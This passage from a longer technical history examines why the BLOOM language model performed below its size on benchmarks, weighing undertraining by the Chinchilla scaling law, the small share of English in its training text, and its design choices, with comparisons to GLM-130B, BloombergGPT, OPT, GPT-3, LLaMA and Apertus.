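Companies and universities also ran BLOOM to compare it with their own models. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), published that October, a month before HELM, includes one such comparison. GLM-130B was a 130-billion-parameter model in English and Chinese from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI.

Outside evaluators compared BLOOM with GLM-130B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects at levels from high school to expert. With five examples in the prompt, GLM-130B scored 44.8 percent and BLOOM scored 12.7 points lower, at about 32 percent. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, GLM-130B scored 80.2 percent with no examples in the prompt and BLOOM scored 13.0 points lower, at about 67 percent.

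These are large gaps, but the team was promoting a competing model and the test conditions favoured it. Zeng and colleagues gave BLOOM the prompts they used for GLM-130B. They took GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9 from earlier work, and OPT-175B's results from Meta's paper because Meta had left their request for access unanswered for months. GLM-130B had also been trained on tasks phrased as instructions, which made up about 5 percent of its pretraining tokens.

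GLM-130B had another advantage on LAMBADA, because it can read the whole passage in both directions, while BLOOM, GPT-3 and OPT-175B read only from left to right. A left-to-right version of GLM-130B did about as well as GPT-3 and OPT-175B, so a good part of its lead over BLOOM came from this difference. Reading direction does not explain why BLOOM also scored 6.5 points below OPT-175B and 8 or 9 below GPT-3 (the paper's figures for GPT-3 vary by a point). LAMBADA requires no instruction-following, so failure to recognise the task is a less likely explanation here than on SuperGLUE.

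*BloombergGPT*, published in March 2023, reported results more favorable to BLOOM. The financial data company Bloomberg had built a 50-billion-parameter model and compared it with BLOOM, OPT-66B and GPT-NeoX. The GPT-3 scores again come from earlier papers.

| Test | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | OPT-66B | GPT-NeoX | GPT-3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIG-bench Hard | 44.9 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 40.3 | – |
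| Science and common-sense questions | 67.0 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 | – |
| MMLU | 39.1 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Finding names in financial text | 64.8 | 62.6 | 58.1 | 59.8 | – |
| Finding companies and giving their stock tickers | 45.4 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 39.3 | – |
| Reading comprehension | 49.4 | 61.2 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 67.0 |
| Grammar, inference and story endings | 58.3 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
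| Financial sentiment | 33.4 | 62.5 | 35.8 | 29.2 | – |

Bloomberg had no obvious reason to flatter BLOOM, so the favourable scores are fairly credible. BLOOM led the models Bloomberg ran on three of the eight lines. One was BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. BLOOM's lead there came mostly from algorithmic puzzles, and almost two-fifths of its margin over BloombergGPT came from one task, which was to close sequences of brackets in the right order. BLOOM scored 42.0 on that task and BloombergGPT scored 15.6. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had scored 28.4.

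The names test used 20 solved examples per prompt, and BLOOM came first on six of the seven datasets. When the models also had to turn company names into stock tickers, BLOOM scored 13 points lower than OPT-66B.

BLOOM has more than two and a half times as many parameters as OPT-66B, yet each model leads on four of the eight results, and two of OPT-66B's leads are under a point. The two had ranked ninth and tenth in HELM, so two independent evaluators found BLOOM roughly level with a much smaller English model on English tasks.

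BLOOM's MMLU score in the table is also about seven points higher than the one implied by Zeng and colleagues' comparison, although both teams tested the same model with five examples. Differences in prompting or scoring are the likely cause. Both teams took the same GPT-3 score from the same earlier work, so BLOOM's gap to GPT-3 shrinks from almost 12 points in Zeng and colleagues' comparison to just under 5 in the table.

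In Bloomberg's results, BLOOM matched GPT-3 in science and mathematics, scoring 36.8 to GPT-3's 36.7, but trailed it by about 7 points in the humanities and 9 in the social sciences.

### Tests of the small BLOOM models

Most researchers could not run the full model, and some studied its smaller siblings instead. Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan (2022), in *Understanding BLOOM*, worked at the investment firm Fidelity and concentrated on versions with 560 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They finetuned these on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that preceded SuperGLUE, and did the same with other models. Here are four of the tasks, scored from 0 to 1:

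| Task | GPT-2, smallest version | BLOOM, 560 million | BLOOM, 1.7 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Inference, three options (MNLI) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STSB) | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, beat both BLOOM models on eight of the nine tasks and tied on the other, although the version tested has only about a quarter as many parameters as the smaller BLOOM model. The larger BLOOM model usually did worse than the smaller one. Dakle and colleagues concluded that BLOOM's performance "does not scale with parameter size".

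The training set-up may explain much of this. The BLOOM models at first gave the same answer to every question on two of the tasks, and they improved after the researchers changed how they padded short texts to equal length. The larger model's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was also 25 times lower than the smaller model's. A score of 0.41, where guessing gets 0.33, is more consistent with a model that had barely started to learn the task than with one that had reached its limit. But the researchers tried other learning rates on a grammar task without improvement, so the set-up may not explain everything.

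Their tests without finetuning gave more mixed results. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-style models did better than the small BLOOM models on 14 of 18 tasks. With four or eight examples, the BLOOM models did better on 10 of the 18. BigScience had also found that the full model improved unusually when given a solved example.

Little of this applies to the 176-billion-parameter model, which is about a hundred times the size of the largest one in the GLUE table. HELM and Bloomberg tested the full model through prompts, without finetuning. The full model also did far better than the small ones in Bawden and Yvon's translation tests.

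## Why BLOOM scored low for its size, and how it has been judged since 2023

In English, BLOOM performed about as well as the much smaller OPT-66B and somewhat worse than GPT-3. Critics have blamed a shortage of training text, the small share of English in that text, and a few unusual design choices. All of these could be true, but a shortage of text should hurt performance in every language, while a shortage of English should hurt it mainly in English.

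### Too few tokens

In March 2022, the month BLOOM's main training run began, the AI company DeepMind published research on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Developers had been following a 2020 rule that ten times as much computation called for 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Their estimates come to about 20 tokens per parameter.

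DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

BLOOM had 366 billion tokens for 176 billion parameters, or about 2.1 per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the total was

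$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (176 \times 10^9) \times (366 \times 10^9) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{23}$$

Setting $D = 20N$ and keeping the same $C$ gives the compute-optimal alternative:

$$N = \sqrt{C/120} \approx 57 \text{ billion}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion}$$

BLOOM's designers reached nearly the same answer in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes the pilot experiments behind the model. They said the new rule would have given 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. By their own fit of the old rule, the best use of the budget was a 392-billion-parameter model trained on only 165 billion tokens. They had already chosen a much smaller model and 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that languages with little text would get enough training data.

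The 25 billion tokens that BigScience added during the run raised the total by only 7 percent. A 57-billion-parameter model would have needed 1.1 trillion tokens, which would have meant going through ROOTS more than three times. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their models on less than one pass through their data, so BigScience could not learn from their results how well repeating text would work. Le Scao and colleagues wrote that the shortage of good multilingual text would have made the recommendation hard to follow even in hindsight.

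The likely cost of the shortage can be estimated from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. For BLOOM the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.24, so about four-fifths of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text.

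The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for BLOOM and 1.95 for the 57-billion-parameter alternative. Though small, this difference is nearly two-thirds of the one the formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores were 7.6 points apart. These comparisons are rough because DeepMind fitted the formula to different text with a different tokenizer, and it does not predict BLOOM's actual loss.

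But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on even less text, 300 billion tokens or 1.7 per parameter, and Meta used no more than that for OPT-175B. By the same formula, GPT-3 should have had a slightly higher loss than BLOOM. Undertraining can help explain why Chinchilla and later models were so much better than BLOOM, but not why GPT-3 and OPT-175B beat it.

### Diluted English

English made up 30 percent of ROOTS by bytes, so BLOOM probably trained on roughly 110 billion English tokens, or 0.6 per parameter. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly English. GLM-130B, which also beat BLOOM on English tests, trained on about 200 billion English tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues.

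BLOOM's training on other languages and code probably made up for some of the English it lacked. Counting only its 110 billion English tokens, the formula predicts a loss about 0.08 higher than GPT-3's, a wider gap than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla. But in HELM, BLOOM was among the five best models at predicting English text, and GPT-3 was not.

The pilot study has the most direct evidence that multilingual training lowers English scores. Le Scao and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on English only and the other on 13 languages. Each was trained on 112 billion tokens of web text from OSCAR. On 27 English tasks, tested zero-shot, the English-only model averaged 41.72 percent and the multilingual one 38.55 percent. Guessing would score 33.3 percent, so the multilingual model's margin over chance was almost two-fifths smaller.

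This is hard to reconcile with BigScience Workshop's claim that multilingual training did not limit BLOOM's English. The pilot is better evidence than the comparison with OPT-175B because the pilot's two models differed only in their training languages.

The loss may be smaller at 176 billion parameters than the three points seen at 1.3 billion, because larger models seem to handle many languages better. Le Scao and colleagues trained a series of multilingual models, and those with fewer than a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training. The researchers thought these models lacked the capacity for so many languages and were forgetting the rarer ones. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, kept improving in every language. The pilot had also given rarer languages extra weight, which left less room for English.

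The quality of BLOOM's English training text may also have lowered its scores. In an engineering test, BigScience trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of English from OSCAR. It averaged 47.09 on the same 27 tasks, while an OpenAI model with about half as many parameters averaged 49.28. The team blamed the poor quality of OSCAR's English. BigScience used a later release of OSCAR in ROOTS and filtered it further, but some of the weakness may have carried over to BLOOM.

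### The design choices

BigScience chose BLOOM's architecture using the same kind of small-scale comparison. Each row below compares two models of 1.3 billion parameters on the 27 English tasks. The table repeats the language comparison to show the relative size of the differences.

| Comparison | Training text | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English only, or 13 languages | OSCAR, 112 billion tokens | 41.72 | 38.55 |
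| Without or with extra normalization | The Pile, 300 billion | 43.46 | 42.24 |
| Rotary or ALiBi position encoding | OSCAR, 112 billion | 41.46 | 43.70 |
| GELU or SwiGLU activation | The Pile, 112 billion | 42.79 | 42.95 |

Of BLOOM's design choices, the extra normalization has the clearest case against it. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Normalization rescales those numbers to a standard range, and most transformers do this at many points inside their layers. BigScience added another normalization step immediately after the embedding. This step had made the unstable 104-billion-parameter trial model much more stable, and the team kept it for BLOOM even though they knew it had lowered scores in the pilot.

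BigScience Workshop acknowledged that BLOOM's new number format might have made this precaution unnecessary. Nobody trained the full model without it, so the actual penalty is unknown.

Zeng and colleagues criticized BigScience for sacrificing performance in this way, but their evidence came from BigScience's own pilot. For GLM-130B, they instead reduced the training updates to the embeddings to a tenth of their normal size. Their run still diverged three times in its late stages, and they found that reducing the updates further helped.

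Critics also point to ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing token order. When the model combines information from earlier tokens, ALiBi gives less weight to tokens that are further back. Most of BLOOM's successors instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position.

BigScience had good reason to choose ALiBi, which beat rotary encoding by more than 2 points in the pilot. But in a model with only 110 million parameters, Zeng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 22.95 with rotary encoding and 24.14 with ALiBi. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The developers of Falcon, a later open model, found a likely advantage for rotary encoding at 1 billion parameters, but at 3 billion the gap was too small to be conclusive. Because the results of these small experiments conflict, ALiBi is an unconvincing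 explanation for a large gap in performance.

The activation function, a simple operation applied inside each layer, made even less difference. In the pilot, SwiGLU gained only 0.16 points over the older GELU. BigScience chose GELU because SwiGLU at first ran more slowly, but it later traced the slowdown to an awkward layer size and recommended SwiGLU for future models.

These differences may not hold for a model more than a hundred times larger. BigScience Workshop raised this doubt itself, citing later research that found that models' internal behaviour changes above 6.7 billion parameters.

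BLOOM's learning-rate schedule was also slightly longer than its training run. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. BigScience planned to lower BLOOM's from $6 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$ over 410 billion tokens, but training stopped at 366 billion. By then the schedule had lowered the rate to about $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$, close to the planned minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues found noticeable harm when a schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run. BLOOM's was 12 percent longer, so the mismatch probably had little effect on its scores.

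### LLaMA and the model everyone hates

BLOOM's reputation suffered further in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta had trained it on a trillion tokens, using about a fifth of BLOOM's computation. Touvron and colleagues did not include BLOOM in their comparisons, but named it among the earlier open models that could not compete with Chinchilla or the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM.

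HumanEval, the Python test, allows a rough comparison of LLaMA-13B and BLOOM. LLaMA-13B solved 15.8 percent of the problems with one attempt and 52.5 percent with a hundred, while BLOOM solved 15.5 and 55.5 percent. Judging by the share of code in each corpus, both had trained on roughly 40 to 45 billion tokens of code. BLOOM therefore did about as well as a model with less than a tenth of its parameters that had trained on about as much code. This fits the view that BLOOM was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

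By January 2024, contempt for BLOOM was common enough to inspire a defence. Evan Dufraisse (2024), in *Bloom, the model everyone hates*, wrote that mentioning the model to engineers and researchers almost always provoked disdain. One typical reply was "We tried it in production, and the results were absolutely terrible." Dufraisse, who was working at the French research institute CEA List, compared the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM with newer models of about the same size. He found few architectural differences that could explain its poor results. The amounts of training text were very different, though:

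| Model | Training tokens | English tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 341 billion | 102 billion |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 1,500 billion | about 1,455 billion |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2,000 billion | about 1,800 billion |

Dufraisse concluded that undertraining was more to blame than outdated architecture. The argument is persuasive, but the smaller BLOOM was undertrained only by comparison with its newer rivals, whose developers had gone far beyond the Chinchilla rule. It was trained on 48 tokens per parameter, more than twice what the rule recommends. Dufraisse acknowledged that the rule describes how to train a model to a given standard with the least compute, and that a model can keep improving well past the recommended amount of text.

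Dufraisse's figures also cannot show whether BLOOM scored low because it had too little text overall or too little English, since Llama 2 had about 6 times as many tokens as BLOOM and about 18 times as many English ones. He relied on published experiments and did not train any models to test the explanation. Better filtering of the newer models' text could also account for some of the gap.

### Training BLOOM further

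A more direct test is to train BLOOM on more text and see whether it improves. Finnish researchers did something close to this in 2023, with co-authors who had worked on BLOOM, including Le Scao, Thomas Wang and Muennighoff. In *FinGPT*, Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (2023) called the model "significantly undertrained for its parameter count". They continued training the full model on a mixture of ROOTS and Finnish, which ROOTS did not officially include, and named the result BLUUMI.

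BLUUMI, a version of BLOOM trained further on Finnish, scored 12 to 18 percentage points higher than BLOOM on a set of Finnish tasks. It also beat the team's own all-Finnish models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, even though those had trained on 300 billion tokens of Finnish (about eight passes through the available text). BLOOM had evidently learned things from other languages that helped with Finnish, and it could still learn a new language.

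The researchers found no significant difference between BLUUMI and BLOOM on English tasks, so the added Finnish did no measurable harm to the model's English. The result is weaker evidence about whether BLOOM was undertrained, because BLUUMI was trained on relatively little additional English. English made up less than a third of ROOTS and an even smaller share of the new mixture. A proper test of undertraining would have continued training on hundreds of billions of tokens of new English text, which BLUUMI's training was not designed to do.

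The Finnish team also used BLOOM's design, including ALiBi, for its smaller models, which matched or beat earlier Finnish models of similar size. The design could therefore produce competitive models, although a different one might have done better.

### BLOOM beside later models

Developers have since moved to much higher ratios of text to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one to two tokens per parameter, and explains that developers now train small models far past the Chinchilla ratio of 20 because small models are cheaper to run. The Chinchilla ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards.

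Apertus, an open multilingual model, had aims close to BLOOM's. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation (BLOOM = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 0.8 |
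| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2.1 | 1 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, 2023 | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-65B, 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1.4 |
| Apertus, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 16 |

About 40 percent of Apertus's training text, some 6 trillion tokens, was in languages other than English. That is 16 times as much text as BLOOM was trained on in all its languages together. With that much text, a developer can include many languages and still train the model on far more English than GPT-3 had. BigScience had neither the text nor the computing power to do this in 2022.

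BLOOM has long been obsolete for practical use. Even in early 2023, LLaMA-13B could run on a single older GPU, while BLOOM needed eight A100s.
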